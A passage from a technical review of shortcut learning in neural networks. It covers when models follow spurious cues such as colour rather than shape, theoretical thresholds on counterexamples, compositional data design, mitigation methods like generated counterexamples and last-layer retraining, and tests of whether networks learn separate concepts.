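The theorem does not give the values of the constants *C*₁ and *C*₂. The second condition holds as long as *k* is at most *d*/(*C*₁·log(3*n*)). As in the worked example, this limit depends on the room for memorising and hardly on the size of the training set. The third condition oddly requires a stronger shortcut when there are fewer exceptions to memorise. The theorem shows only that the three conditions are sufficient for the shortcut to win, and the third probably comes from the method of proof.

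Puli and colleagues also ran a simulation with *B* = 10, *d* = 300 and 1,000 training examples, of which about 100 were counterexamples. The model got every training example right but only about 30% of new counterexamples. The worked formula gives a tie at about 74 counterexamples, so it wrongly predicts that the target wins narrowly. One likely reason is that the 1,000 examples shared 298 noise inputs, so the details were not fully private to each example. Another is that gradient descent may not have reached the smallest weights, even after 50,000 passes through the data. The formula is useful for seeing what raises or lowers a threshold, but not for calculating its value.

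The simulated model had fewer weights than training examples, so a model doesn't need to be oversized to memorise exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that, when there are fewer inputs than examples, a training goal that requires exactly the same score for every training example removes the shortcut, because only the target rule can meet it. In the worked example, all the training scores are already equal, but the model still follows colour when there are fewer than 24 counterexamples, because it can use a detail unique to each exception.

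### When the share matters

Models can follow a shortcut even when there is nothing to memorise, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied a linear model with a target input, a shortcut input and no details unique to individual examples. Its max-margin solution ignores the shortcut, however rare the counterexamples are. But when the researchers stopped gradient descent after a finite time, the model still relied on the shortcut, and relied on it more when counterexamples were rarer.

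The first training step shows why. At that point every example has equal influence. If *q* is the share of counterexamples, the step adds 1 to shape's contribution for every *B*²·(1 − 2*q*) that it adds to colour's. Shape leads from the start only if

*q* > (1 − 1/*B*²)/2

For *B* = 5, this is 48%. In the worked example with 1,000 images, the model therefore needs 480 counterexamples to follow shape rather than colour at the beginning of training, and about 24 to do so at the end. With any number in between, it follows colour at first and switches to shape later, if training goes on long enough. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a condition of the same form for the early training of neural networks, using a standard approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights.

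The switch from colour to shape can take a very long time, because examples lose influence as the model fits them better. Suppose that shape and colour are equally strong and training uses the exponential loss, which weights each example by e^(−score). Colour's contribution then settles at ½·ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), where *q* is the fraction of counterexamples. Shape's contribution keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. For it to become ten times colour's takes about 10,000 times as long with 2% counterexamples as with 10%. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds with the same logarithmic dependence on time for a wider class of linear problems.

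They also tested whether the share of counterexamples affects neural networks when the number of distinct counterexamples stays fixed. They made two copies of a set of images and added a cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the contradicting one by ten to one. The duplicates added no new images to memorise, yet networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue, both with handwritten digits and with small photographs.

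The share of counterexamples also matters when the target itself is unreliable. Suppose that shape gives the wrong answer on 5% of images because their outlines are blurred. A model that follows shape must then memorise 50 exceptions in a set of 1,000 images and 500 in a set of 10,000. Following colour takes less memorising as long as there are fewer counterexamples than exceptions to shape. Because those exceptions grow in number with the training set, the threshold is a share of roughly 5%. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with a noisy target and very rare counterexamples, at most about one in 2,000.

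This predicts that removing common examples will help, even though it adds no information. In the hair-colour task, Sagawa and colleagues discarded images until every group was as small as the rarest one, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on these images misclassified 15.1% of the images in its worst group, compared with more than 60% when it trained on the full set of weighted images.

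The share of counterexamples alone does not predict the result either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, trained an ordinary network on coloured digits at two training-set sizes, with colour and digit paired equally strongly in both. With 500 images, it scored 69% after the pairing changed, compared with 82% for a network that saw the digits in grey. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90% and 93%. The extra images made the digits easier to learn, but they also reduced the accuracy lost to colour from 13 percentage points to 3.

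A designer can separate the two effects by putting the same 50 counterexamples into training sets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 images, and training a network on each set until its results stop changing. Accuracy on the conflict test should end up about the same for all three networks if memorisation limits it, but should fall as the set grows if the counterexamples' share of the set matters.

### Simple shortcuts and complex targets

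The linear models receive shape as an input, but a real network has to learn to detect it from pixels, which may take much longer than learning to detect colour. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied this difference using *parity* functions. The parity of a group of inputs, each +1 or −1, is their product. Changing any one input flips the sign of the product, so a network gains nothing from using only some of the inputs, and larger groups are much harder to learn.

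In one of their set-ups, the shortcut was the parity of four inputs and the target was the parity of ten others. Their formula for the first training step gives the shortcut an advantage of order *n*³·(1 − 2*q*), where *n* is the total number of inputs and *q* is the fraction of counterexamples in the data. With 50 inputs, *n*³ is 125,000, so the shortcut can have an advantage even when 49% of the data are counterexamples.

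Once the network has learned the shortcut, it learns the target more slowly. The best prediction from the shortcut alone gives the common answer a probability of 1 − *q*. Each common example then influences training in proportion to its remaining error, *q*, and each counterexample in proportion to 1 − *q*. Weighting these by how often they occur gives

(1 − *q*)·*q* + *q*·(1 − *q*) = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

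Without a correlation, the corresponding figure is ½, so the target receives only 4*q*(1 − *q*) of its usual push: 36% with 10% counterexamples, 8% with 2% and 4% with 1%. Each counterexample has a strong influence, but there are few of them, and the many common examples have almost stopped contributing.

This slows learning but does not prevent it. In Qiu and colleagues' main experiments, the network received new examples at every step, so memorising old ones did not help, and it eventually learned the target perfectly even with 1% counterexamples. With a limited training set, slower learning led to worse results. Their theory is incomplete because it assumes that the network divides into one part for the shortcut and another for the target, as their trained networks did, and it analyses the stages of learning separately.

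*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the whole process for one simple problem. The label is the XOR of two inputs, meaning whether they differ, so neither input predicts it alone. The shortcut is a third input that usually equals the label, and the remaining inputs are noise. The model is a two-layer network trained by ordinary gradient descent on a new batch of examples at each step.

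They prove that if the share of counterexamples shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as the number of inputs *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the common examples and 0% on the counterexamples. This holds after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially at first. The network then becomes so confident on the common examples that they barely change its weights, and the XOR weights stay small.

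The theorem describes what happens as *d* grows without limit, so it gives no threshold for a particular network. In one training run of a simulation with 100 inputs, the shortcut still suppressed XOR even though about 500 of the 5,000 examples in each batch were counterexamples. The examples were new in every batch, so the network could not memorise them. With larger shares of counterexamples, XOR eventually overtook the shortcut in some neurons, but the network also kept the shortcut.

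LaBonte and Muthukumar also estimate how long this takes, using a simplified model of a single neuron. The XOR weight grows at the rate

2*q*(1 − *q*)·ln((1 − *q*)/*q*)

If it starts at 0.01, cutting the share of counterexamples from 10% to 1% makes the wait about 4.7 times as long. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only a limited amount of training.

### When removing a shortcut is computationally hard

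A better training method may not always find the target from the same data. Zhou and colleagues prove that no fast method can find it in some problems they constructed, if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume. Their learner gets several training sets that differ in how the shortcuts relate to the label, as in the two-colour version of Coloured MNIST, and has to find the features whose relation to the label stays the same. In these problems, trying every possibility would identify the right feature from a modest amount of data, but any fast method that found it would also solve the search problem. Similar problems are widely believed to be hard, but the researchers do not derive their assumption from an established one.

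They also calculate how much data is enough when computing time is unlimited. If the target occupies *r* of the *d* dimensions of the input, the critical number of examples in each training set is proportional to

*r*(*d* − *r*)/(*E*·*γ*²)

where *E* is the number of training sets and *γ* measures how much the shortcuts differ between them. Doubling the number of sets halves the requirement, while doubling the difference between them cuts it to a quarter. If the shortcuts behave identically in every set, no amount of data is enough under this approach. The formula applies to linear data with bell-shaped noise, and it requires the sets to differ along every shortcut direction.

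Computational hardness probably doesn't explain why networks ignore blue squares. In a standard confounded-attribute test, the labels in the single training set always agree with shape, so the counterexamples already rule out colour. Zhou and colleagues also describe several kinds of problem that fast methods can solve, and suggest that Coloured MNIST and the bird and hair-colour datasets roughly belong to one of them. Hardness is a more plausible obstacle when the target is a complicated combination of many features, such as a large parity.

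### What the models leave out

All these models give the shortcut only two values, so they miss much of what happens with several colours. In DiagViB-6, varying the hues of two shapes barely helped with a third shape that kept its own hue. The formula in the worked example cannot reproduce that result, because any counterexample weakens the single colour input for every shape.

The linear models also fix the strength of each attribute and the size of the private details. In a deep network, both change as the layers learn, and a detector learned for one set of images may later help with another. Nobody can measure *s* from a dataset before training, so a designer cannot use the formula to calculate a threshold from *B* and *s*.

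The theory also leaves out common training practices that should affect memorisation. If the training program randomly crops or shifts each image on every pass, a speck in the corner no longer reliably identifies a particular blue square. On the memorisation account, this should lower the threshold, as long as the outline stays intact. The opposite test is to stamp a different random mark on each blue square and leave the conflict test unmarked. If the account is right, stronger marks should raise the number of counterexamples the network needs.

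## Choosing the counterexamples, and what can replace them

For a fixed number of counterexamples, many different combinations of shape and colour help more than many images of one combination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of combinations and the number of images separately. They trained a ResNet-50 to name two attributes of each image, such as a digit and its colour, and tested it only on combinations missing from training. With 60,000 coloured digits, the network scored 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of ten colours and 95.1% when each appeared in eight. The score averages digit and colour accuracy, so if the network named every colour correctly, its digit accuracy rose from 32% to about 90%.

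Adding images of the same combinations helped far less than adding new combinations. When each value was paired with only one value of the other attribute, quadrupling the training set still left accuracy on new combinations 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. In a test with photographs of real objects, where each of three shapes appeared in two of three colours, extra combinations helped but extra images did not.

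Incomplete variety can push a network's accuracy below chance. When each of three digits appeared in only two of three colours in training, digit accuracy on the missing combinations fell by about 78 points, to roughly 22%, compared with 33% for guessing. Each colour had ruled out one digit during training, and that digit was the correct answer in the test.

### Why two colours per shape can be enough

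Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value are enough if the network's encoding of an object is already the sum of a shape part and a colour part. On the four-by-four grid, their layout gives each shape its own colour and the next one along:

| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | in training | in training | | |
| Circle | | in training | in training | |
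| Triangle | | | in training | in training |
| Star | in training | | | in training |

Red circles are missing. But if encodings are sums, a blue circle and a blue square differ only in their shape parts, so swapping one shape part for the other turns a red square into a red circle:

*f*(red circle) = *f*(red square) − *f*(blue square) + *f*(blue circle)

All three encodings on the right come from training images, and the same step gives the other seven missing encodings. A linear classifier can then name the shape in all 16 cells, provided that no change of colour affects the encoding in the same way as a change of shape. To guarantee this, the proof requires the shape and colour parts to span 2*n* − 1 dimensions when each attribute has *n* values. With four values, that is seven dimensions: three for differences between shapes, three for differences between colours and one for the average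 encoding.

The proof contains a small mistake. It treats the eight training encodings as independent equations, but the four original pairs include every shape and every colour once, and so do the four new combinations, so the two groups have the same sum and one of the eight combinations is redundant. The conclusion still holds, because the equations leave only a constant undetermined. It could be subtracted from every shape part and added to every colour part, and it cancels when the parts are added. Adding blue squares, green circles and yellow triangles to the original pairs is enough to determine the rest, so *n* shapes and *n* colours need only *n* − 1 new combinations.

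The new combinations do have to connect all the shapes through shared colours. Suppose squares and circles each come in red and blue, while triangles and stars each come in green and yellow. Every shape has two colours, but no chain of shared colours connects squares to triangles, so a model can still use colour to narrow the choice to two shapes. Eulig and colleagues' mixed design had the same gap, which may help to explain why varying the hues of two shapes barely helped with the third.

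The condition on the encoding is demanding. Changing red to blue must shift the encoding by the same amount for a square as for a star, and confounded training gives a network little reason to learn this. Uselis and colleagues measured how close their networks came:

| Share of combinations in training | What the encoding was like | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Probes read the attributes less than 80% of the time | About the same as guessing |
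| 25% to 75% | Probes read the attributes perfectly | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | Sums of parts explained over 80% of the variation | Over 90% on most datasets |

A network trained from scratch learned the required encoding only after seeing most of the combinations that would be unnecessary under the theorem. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

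Pretrained networks start out closer to the condition. The researchers calculated the separate parts from two combinations per value and used them to classify new combinations. In every dataset, the best pretrained network exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute, but none was perfect throughout. CLIP, trained on captioned images, did best on colour, and DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images, did best on shape.

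### Image generators with missing diagonals

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, ran a similar experiment on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. They left out 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 of the ten diagonals in a ten-by-ten grid of combinations. A diagonal is a set of ten combinations that uses every value once, so the training data excluded up to 80 of the 100 combinations. They used training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 images and kept each size nearly constant as they removed diagonals.

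Depending on the task, the models had to draw a sphere and a cube in two given colours, a given number of spheres in a given colour, or a coloured sphere in a given direction from a brown one. The researchers generated 50 images per combination and checked them with separate classifiers, which were almost always right on reconstructed real images.

The models stayed accurate at colour pairs and directions on combinations from training, however many diagonals were missing. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell in all three tasks as the gaps grew, least for colour pairs and most for directions. With half the grid missing, the colour errors were near misses, such as red or blue for purple, and the counts were usually off by one. The direction errors had no clear pattern. Larger training sets raised accuracy on missing combinations but did not stop the decline, and longer training made no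 difference.

With eight diagonals missing, each value appears in two of the remaining 20 combinations, the same layout as in the proof, yet accuracy was lowest in this case. This does not contradict the proof, which is about classifiers, but it suggests that these generators do not assemble images from separate parts in the way the proof requires.

The choice of diagonals may have made the colour task harder than necessary. The first diagonal removed contained the ten pairs in which the sphere and the cube have the same colour, so a model trained without it had no examples of matching colours. That gap is more systematic than the one left by removing ten random combinations.

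### Order and timing

Counterexamples can also come too late in training. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset called ConCon, in which the shortcut changes between three stages of training. Each image shows four objects, and the label is positive if they include both a sphere and a small cube. The shortcut is a blue object in the first stage, a metal object in the second and a large object in the third. In each stage, every positive image contains an object of that kind and no negative image does. Each stage has 6,000 training images.

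In the strict version, the other two shortcuts vary freely within each stage. The second stage, for example, includes negative images with blue objects and positive images without them, which are counterexamples to the blue rule. No stage contains counterexamples to its own shortcut. In the disjoint version, each shortcut appears only in its own stage. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 in several ways and tested it on images with no pairing:

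| Training | Strict version | Disjoint version |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages together | 95.7% | 50.0% |
| Each stage added to the earlier ones | 72.6% | 49.9% |
| One stage after another | 50.0% | 48.1% |

Joint training on the strict version came close to the 97.0% the network reached when trained on unpaired images. On the disjoint version, joint training failed because one rule, "contains something blue, metal or large", fits all 18,000 training images. About 99.8% of random four-object scenes contain such an object if their properties are drawn evenly, so a network following this rule calls nearly every test image positive and scores 50%. Pooling data from several biased sources therefore helps only if the sources contain counterexamples to one another's shortcuts.

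The 72.6% is more worrying because, by the last stage, this network was training on the same 18,000 images as the jointly trained one. It still scored 23 points lower, apparently because it had learned a shortcut at the start and never fully dropped it. With only 100 earlier images kept for rehearsal, it scored 51.0%, no better than guessing. But the effect of order depends on the model. A second model, which first extracts each object's properties, scored 69.9% when the stages' images accumulated and 70.8% when it saw them all together.

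Park and colleagues tried the reverse order, breaking the pairing at the start. On simple drawings, the small convolutional network got 5.6% of conflict items right after ordinary training, but 81.2% if it first trained on randomly textured shapes. With photographs, the advantage did not last. Networks that began with random textures got 30.5% of conflict items right, but this fell to 4.7% after one pass through strongly paired images and to zero after 48 passes.

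Keeping counterexamples in the data throughout training, including any later fine-tuning, is safer than either order. If they become available only after a model has been trained, retraining from scratch on the combined data is safer than continuing from the old weights.

### Explanations that name the attribute

A designer can also tell the model which attribute matters. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, agents learned to find the odd one out while colour, shape and texture coincided. Some of them also had to predict short texts that described the objects and explained why a choice was right or wrong, but mentioned only one of the three attributes. The rewards stayed the same.

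In the test, a different object was the odd one out in each attribute, and the agents received no texts. Agents trained on explanations about one attribute (shape, colour or texture) chose the object that was odd in that attribute more than 85% of the time. Each condition had three runs. Related experiments showed that the agents had to predict the texts to benefit. Supplying the same texts as input did not help, and neither did predicting texts unrelated to the scene.

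This result probably does not carry over to a training set in which every square is red. In the agents' training, the only confound was that the object that was the odd one out in colour was also the odd one out in shape. Colours and shapes were still paired differently from one episode to the next, so an agent could predict the word "square" reliably only by detecting squares. If every square is red, a model can predict the word by detecting red, and the explanation adds nothing. Explanations can direct a model towards an attribute only if the training images already vary that attribute independently.

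The texts also take a lot of labelling. In these experiments, a program that knew every object's properties wrote them throughout training. The agents knew no language beforehand and needed many repetitions of similar texts. Outside a simulation, people or a separate captioning model would have to write the texts.

Degrading the images does not replace counterexamples. When Park and colleagues degraded their photographs but left the texture perfectly paired with the object, classifiers trained on fixed encoders got only 5.6% of conflict items right, compared with 11.4% with clear training images.

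### Generated counterexamples

If the missing images are hard to collect, an image generator may be able to make them. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, edit existing images in four steps:

1. A fixed network encodes the image.
2. A program shifts the encoding along one direction, such as background brightness, to the edge of the range found in real data.
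3. A diffusion model turns the shifted encoding back into an image.
4. If the edit changes the classifier's answer, a teacher checks whether the target attribute changed too. If it did not, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

In the researchers' simplest test, the target was the brightness of a square and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. The two matched in 98% of the training images. They generated 800 images for training and 200 for validation, then fine-tuned the classifier once. They measured the gain on test images where the two were uncorrelated. The gain is roughly the share of the classifier's errors that the correction removed.

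| Method | Gain |
|---|---|
| Retraining only the last layer | 2.0% |
| Giving extra weight to the worst-performing group | 20.8% |
| Suppressing the shortcut's direction inside the network | 56.2% |
| Adding generated counterexamples | 80.1% |

The reweighting methods could use only the 2% of images that already broke the pairing. Generated images also helped in harder cases, but less. The gain averaged 35.5% on portraits, where hair colour was paired with sex in 98% of images. On tissue slides, where the hospital matched the tumour label in every training image, the gain averaged 35.0%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs.

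On the images of squares, the editing method produced 47.8 edits per second on one graphics processor, so 1,000 edits take about 21 seconds. A method that searches for each edit separately would need about 14 hours for the same number. Its average gain on these images was higher, 90.6% against 77.0%, so the extra time can be worth it for a small dataset.

The teacher is harder to obtain, because in most of the experiments it was a classifier trained on data without the shortcut, and a designer who needs this method is unlikely to have one. A person can instead look at a few examples of each edit direction and judge the direction as a whole. This worked just as well on the squares, but on the portraits it reduced the gain from 32.7% to 20.9% in a single run, because the directions did not separate the attributes as cleanly.

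The method also needs an encoder that can change one attribute without changing the other. For the squares, the researchers trained the encoder on the known properties of the images and used labels to find the directions, so they had largely separated the two attributes before making any edits. A designer who has only red squares and blue circles cannot train such an encoder from those images, so a pretrained encoder, which the researchers used for the portraits and the slides, is more realistic.

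### Correcting a trained model with 50 labels

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues suppress the shortcut as the model runs, without changing the classifier's weights. They first train a sparse autoencoder without labels. This is a small network that rewrites the classifier's internal activations using many units, only a few of them active at a time. They then use a few images labelled for the presence of the shortcut to find the 1% of units that correlate with it most strongly, and set those units to zero. The autoencoder converts the result back into activations, which the classifier's original output layer uses to give the answer.

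The main test used photographs of skin lesions. Coloured bandages appeared in half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, and a ResNet-50 correctly classified 33.5% of malignant lesions with bandages. The correction raised this to 74.3% using 50 labelled images, 25 of benign lesions with bandages and 25 of benign lesions without. Retraining the last layer instead gave 20.6% with 25 images from each of the four groups, and 73.0% with 200 from each.

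The muting method did less well elsewhere. On birds against misleading backgrounds, it raised AlexNet's accuracy on the worst group from 20.2% to 45.6%, while retraining the last layer reached 58.4% with 25 images per group. Extra labels rarely helped it much, but the alternatives often improved with more data. Each test group had only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

For squares and circles, the equivalent would be 25 red squares and 25 blue ones. Since all 50 are squares, a unit that detects only squares would not correlate with the colour labels and would not be muted. With red squares and blue circles, the method could mute units that detect shape along with those that detect colour. The method therefore still needs counterexamples, but only to locate the shortcut. The classifier must also have already learned to detect shape, because muting units cannot add an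 ability the network lacks.

### Which option to use

These studies used different data and measures, so their results do not rank the options. What each one requires is a better guide:

| Situation | Option | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New images are easy to make | Spread counterexamples over many combinations and keep them in throughout training | Control over both attributes |
| Only a few new combinations are available | Choose combinations that link all the shapes and colours, and use a pretrained encoder | An encoding close to a sum of parts |
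| Counterexamples arrive after training | Retrain from the start on the combined data | The original data and enough computing time |
| A large pool of game levels contains unidentified counterexamples | Select levels by regret | A good estimate of the best possible reward |
| The attributes vary independently, but the reward does not show which one matters | Train the model to predict explanations | Accurate texts about many examples |
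| Real counterexamples are hard to collect | Generate them | An encoder that separates the attributes, and a teacher |
| Retraining the model is impractical | Mute the units that respond to the shortcut | A few dozen labelled images and a model that already detects the target |

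## Judging whether the model has learned separate concepts

Muting the units that respond to colour works only if the network encodes shape separately from colour, and the conflict test can't show whether it does.

The statement that a network "has learned shape as a separate concept" covers four claims, each with its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The network follows shape | On conflict items, it gives the answer that matches the shape |
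| Shape is readable | A probe can tell squares from circles using the network's activations |
| Shape is removable | A researcher can delete shape from the activations and still read colour from them |
| Shape is used | After the deletion, the network confuses squares with circles but responds to colour as before |

The claims are listed from weakest to strongest, but a stronger claim can be true of a network even when a weaker one is false. For example, a network may encode shape in a form that can be read out and removed, yet still base its answers on colour.

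### Lovering and Pavlick's tests

Lovering and Pavlick based their tests on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts. On Fodor's account, a complex concept such as "blue square" gets its content from its parts, "square" is the same wherever it occurs, and concepts cause behaviour. Lovering and Pavlick designed the 18 artificial categories to fit this account, with each category combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge styles. A "dax", for instance, is a horizontal arrangement of clean-edged ovals.

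To test whether a probe could read layout, the researchers trained one on three categories with different layouts but the same shape and edges, then tested it on categories with other shapes or edges. A probe that had found a general encoding of "horizontal" would still work on horizontal rectangles, whereas one that had learned to detect horizontal ovals would fail. Accuracy across layout, shape and edge style was about 75%. Guessing would give 33% for layout or shape and 50% for edge style. Probes trained on 15 categories and tested on three new ones did better.

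The probe had not been trained on these combinations, but the network may have been. Lovering and Pavlick had trained two of their five networks to classify images from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show how those two encode a combination they have never seen.

To remove an attribute, the researchers fitted a linear classifier for it and flattened the activations along the direction the classifier used. They counted a removal as successful if probes could no longer detect that attribute but still identified the other two more than 75% of the time, a threshold they call arbitrary. All the models largely passed. When the probes had been trained on only three categories, removing one attribute sometimes damaged another.

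The models failed only the test of use, because the category classifier could still distinguish the values of a deleted attribute. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may encode "horizontal oval" as a unit of its own, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and that the classifier may use only the combined unit. The failure would be less serious if the network built the combined unit from the separate ones.

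Probes were used to look for signs of separate concepts in the networks' layers. As expected, they could read the separate attributes in earlier layers than the categories, and their overall error rates roughly matched the category classifier's. But on individual images, the probes and the classifier mostly made different mistakes until the final layer. This mismatch doesn't settle the question, because if a layer cannot distinguish ovals from rectangles, the probes and the classifier will both be guessing, and their guesses will often differ.

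The deletion method has its own limits too, so the failure is only weak evidence that the networks don't use the attributes.

### Failing the conflict test with the concept intact

A simple numerical example can test Lovering and Pavlick's remark that a naive Bayes classifier could also lose accuracy under a colour pairing. Suppose a program has separate detectors for shape and colour. The shape detector is right 98% of the time and the colour detector is always right. The program learns from images whose colour matches their shape 99% of the time, and it treats the two detectors' outputs as independent evidence.

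When the program is given a blue square and its shape detector correctly reports a square, that reading favours "square" by 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. The colour favours "circle" by 99 to 1, so the program answers "circle". It answers "circle" for every blue square and "square" for every red circle, so it scores 0% on the conflict test. If the shape detector were right 99.5% of the time, its reading would carry odds of 199 to 1, enough to outweigh the colour, and the program would score 99.5%. The two programs' concepts are equally separate, and the only difference is how reliable the shape detector is.

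Neural networks, too, often encode the target attribute but base their answers on the shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, varying how often the background matched the bird. They tested each network on ordinary photographs and on birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, the kind of image the network classified least accurately.

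| Training images with a matching background | Ordinary photographs | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained without examples of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, yet it recognised birds about as well as the others once the misleading background was removed. But all three networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds there.

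The researchers got similar results without pretraining, using images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and was the shortcut. The bottom half was the target and was harder to classify. It showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the two halves were perfectly paired, the network scored 0% on the worst group.

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the network's last layer, which turns activations into an answer, with one fitted on a small set of images without the pairing. They left the rest unchanged. This procedure, *last-layer retraining*, amounts to training a probe and using its output as the network's answer. Accuracy on the worst group was then high for the digits and the clothes but not for the vehicles. When 1% of the training images broke the pairing, the procedure worked for all three. It also worked on coloured digits, including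 cases where the original network had scored 0%.

Last-layer retraining can provide good evidence that a network encodes the target without following it, but not that the network could have switched to the target by itself, because the new layer learns from images that break the pairing. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the procedure helps mainly because the new images are better balanced. Retraining on images with the same imbalance as the original training set brought no improvement.

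Training methods designed to overcome shortcuts may mostly change how the last layer weighs the attributes, rather than how well the network encodes them. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training with a method that minimises the error on the worst group. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with the other method. Retraining the last layer brought these to 91.1% and 90%. Across six datasets of images and text, no special method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ordinary training after the last layer was retrained.

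Retraining the last layer doesn't fully remove the shortcut. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) used two-part images with a digit as the shortcut and a photograph as the target. They replaced one part at a time with the same part of another image and measured how much the network's output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect before retraining and 81.6% after it, compared with 95.6% in a network trained on data without the shortcut.

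Chew and Wang trace the remainder to a step just before the last layer, where the network averages each channel of its activations over the whole image. Many channels responded to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another, and averaging mixed the two responses. Replacing the average with a module that learned which places to weight raised the photograph's share to 95.2%. This suggests that a probe on the last layer can understate how separate two attributes are earlier in the network. The module suits attributes in different parts of the image and would probably help less with a red square, whose colour and outline are in the same place.

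### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit

Park, Okawa and colleagues, in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a similar gap in image generators. They trained small diffusion models to draw large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles. They saved copies of each model during training and tested every copy in three ways:

- They gave the ordinary description of a small blue circle.
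- They exaggerated the colour in the description, asking for a stronger blue than any in training.
- They added or subtracted the component for a concept, such as "blue", inside the model.

With the ordinary description, some of the five runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. With either of the other methods, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps. The researchers describe this as a difference between *competence* (having an ability) and *performance* (showing it in response to a given prompt).

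Neither intervention worked much before 6,000 steps, and both began to work at about the same time in every run. This suggests that they revealed an ability the model already had instead of supplying it. The researchers also took the part of a fully trained model that processes the description and put it into earlier copies. Copies from about the same point in training onward then drew the right image. The model apparently had the concepts by then but had not yet linked the description to them.

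The result was more extreme with photographs of faces. A model whose training data included no women with hats failed to generate them on request at any point in 2 million training steps. From about step 500,000, however, researchers could get it to produce such images by changing its internal activations.

Park, Okawa and colleagues came closer to testing a confounded attribute when they trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the word "red" in some triangle descriptions. As they hid it more often, the image for "blue triangle" changed from blue to purple, then red, because the models had learned redness as part of the concept of a triangle. When the word was hidden half the time, three of five runs still failed to produce a blue triangle from the ordinary prompt after 2,000 steps, but exaggerating the colour produced one in all five runs after about 1,000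 steps.

These models had seen three of the four combinations, so size or shape sometimes varied separately from colour in their training data. The experiments don't show that a model trained only on red squares and blue circles has hidden, separate concepts of shape and colour.

### Passing the test without the concept

The opposite mistake is to infer from correct answers that a model has learned separate concepts. In some systems, a network names the concepts in an image and fixed rules derive the label from those names. The network can fit the training labels as well as possible while assigning concepts that don't match the true ones. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define this as a *reasoning shortcut* in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

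Their main example is a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should, so its stop-or-go labels are all correct. The error becomes dangerous if an ambulance uses the same network with a rule that lets the ambulance ignore red lights in an emergency.

Marconato and colleagues also count the possible assignments. If *g* stands for the true concepts in an image, *α* for the network's assignment and *β* for the rule that gives the label, then an assignment fits the training data perfectly when

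*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*)

for every *g* in the training set. Suppose each image contains two objects, each either a red square or a blue circle, and the label states whether they match in both shape and colour. The network can assign one of four names to each kind of object: red square, blue square, red circle or blue circle. Every label will be right as long as the two kinds get different names, which allows 4 × 3 = 12 assignments. Only one of them is correct. In another, the network calls blue circles "blue squares", so it labels every training image correctly without distinguishing shapes at all.

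*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) includes tasks in which a model can predict the right label while confusing the concepts behind it. In one, the label depends on whether two objects share both shape and colour. If some combinations are missing from training, a network can mistake blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa. In another, the label depends on whether two pictures follow the same pattern of shapes and colours. The researchers scored labels and concepts by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections. A classifier built on CLIP scored 0.99 for labels but 0.32 for concepts.

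The low concept score is partly due to noise from the method used to extract concepts from the network. But a system with explicitly named concepts also scored low on concepts, at 0.25, compared with 0.87 for labels.

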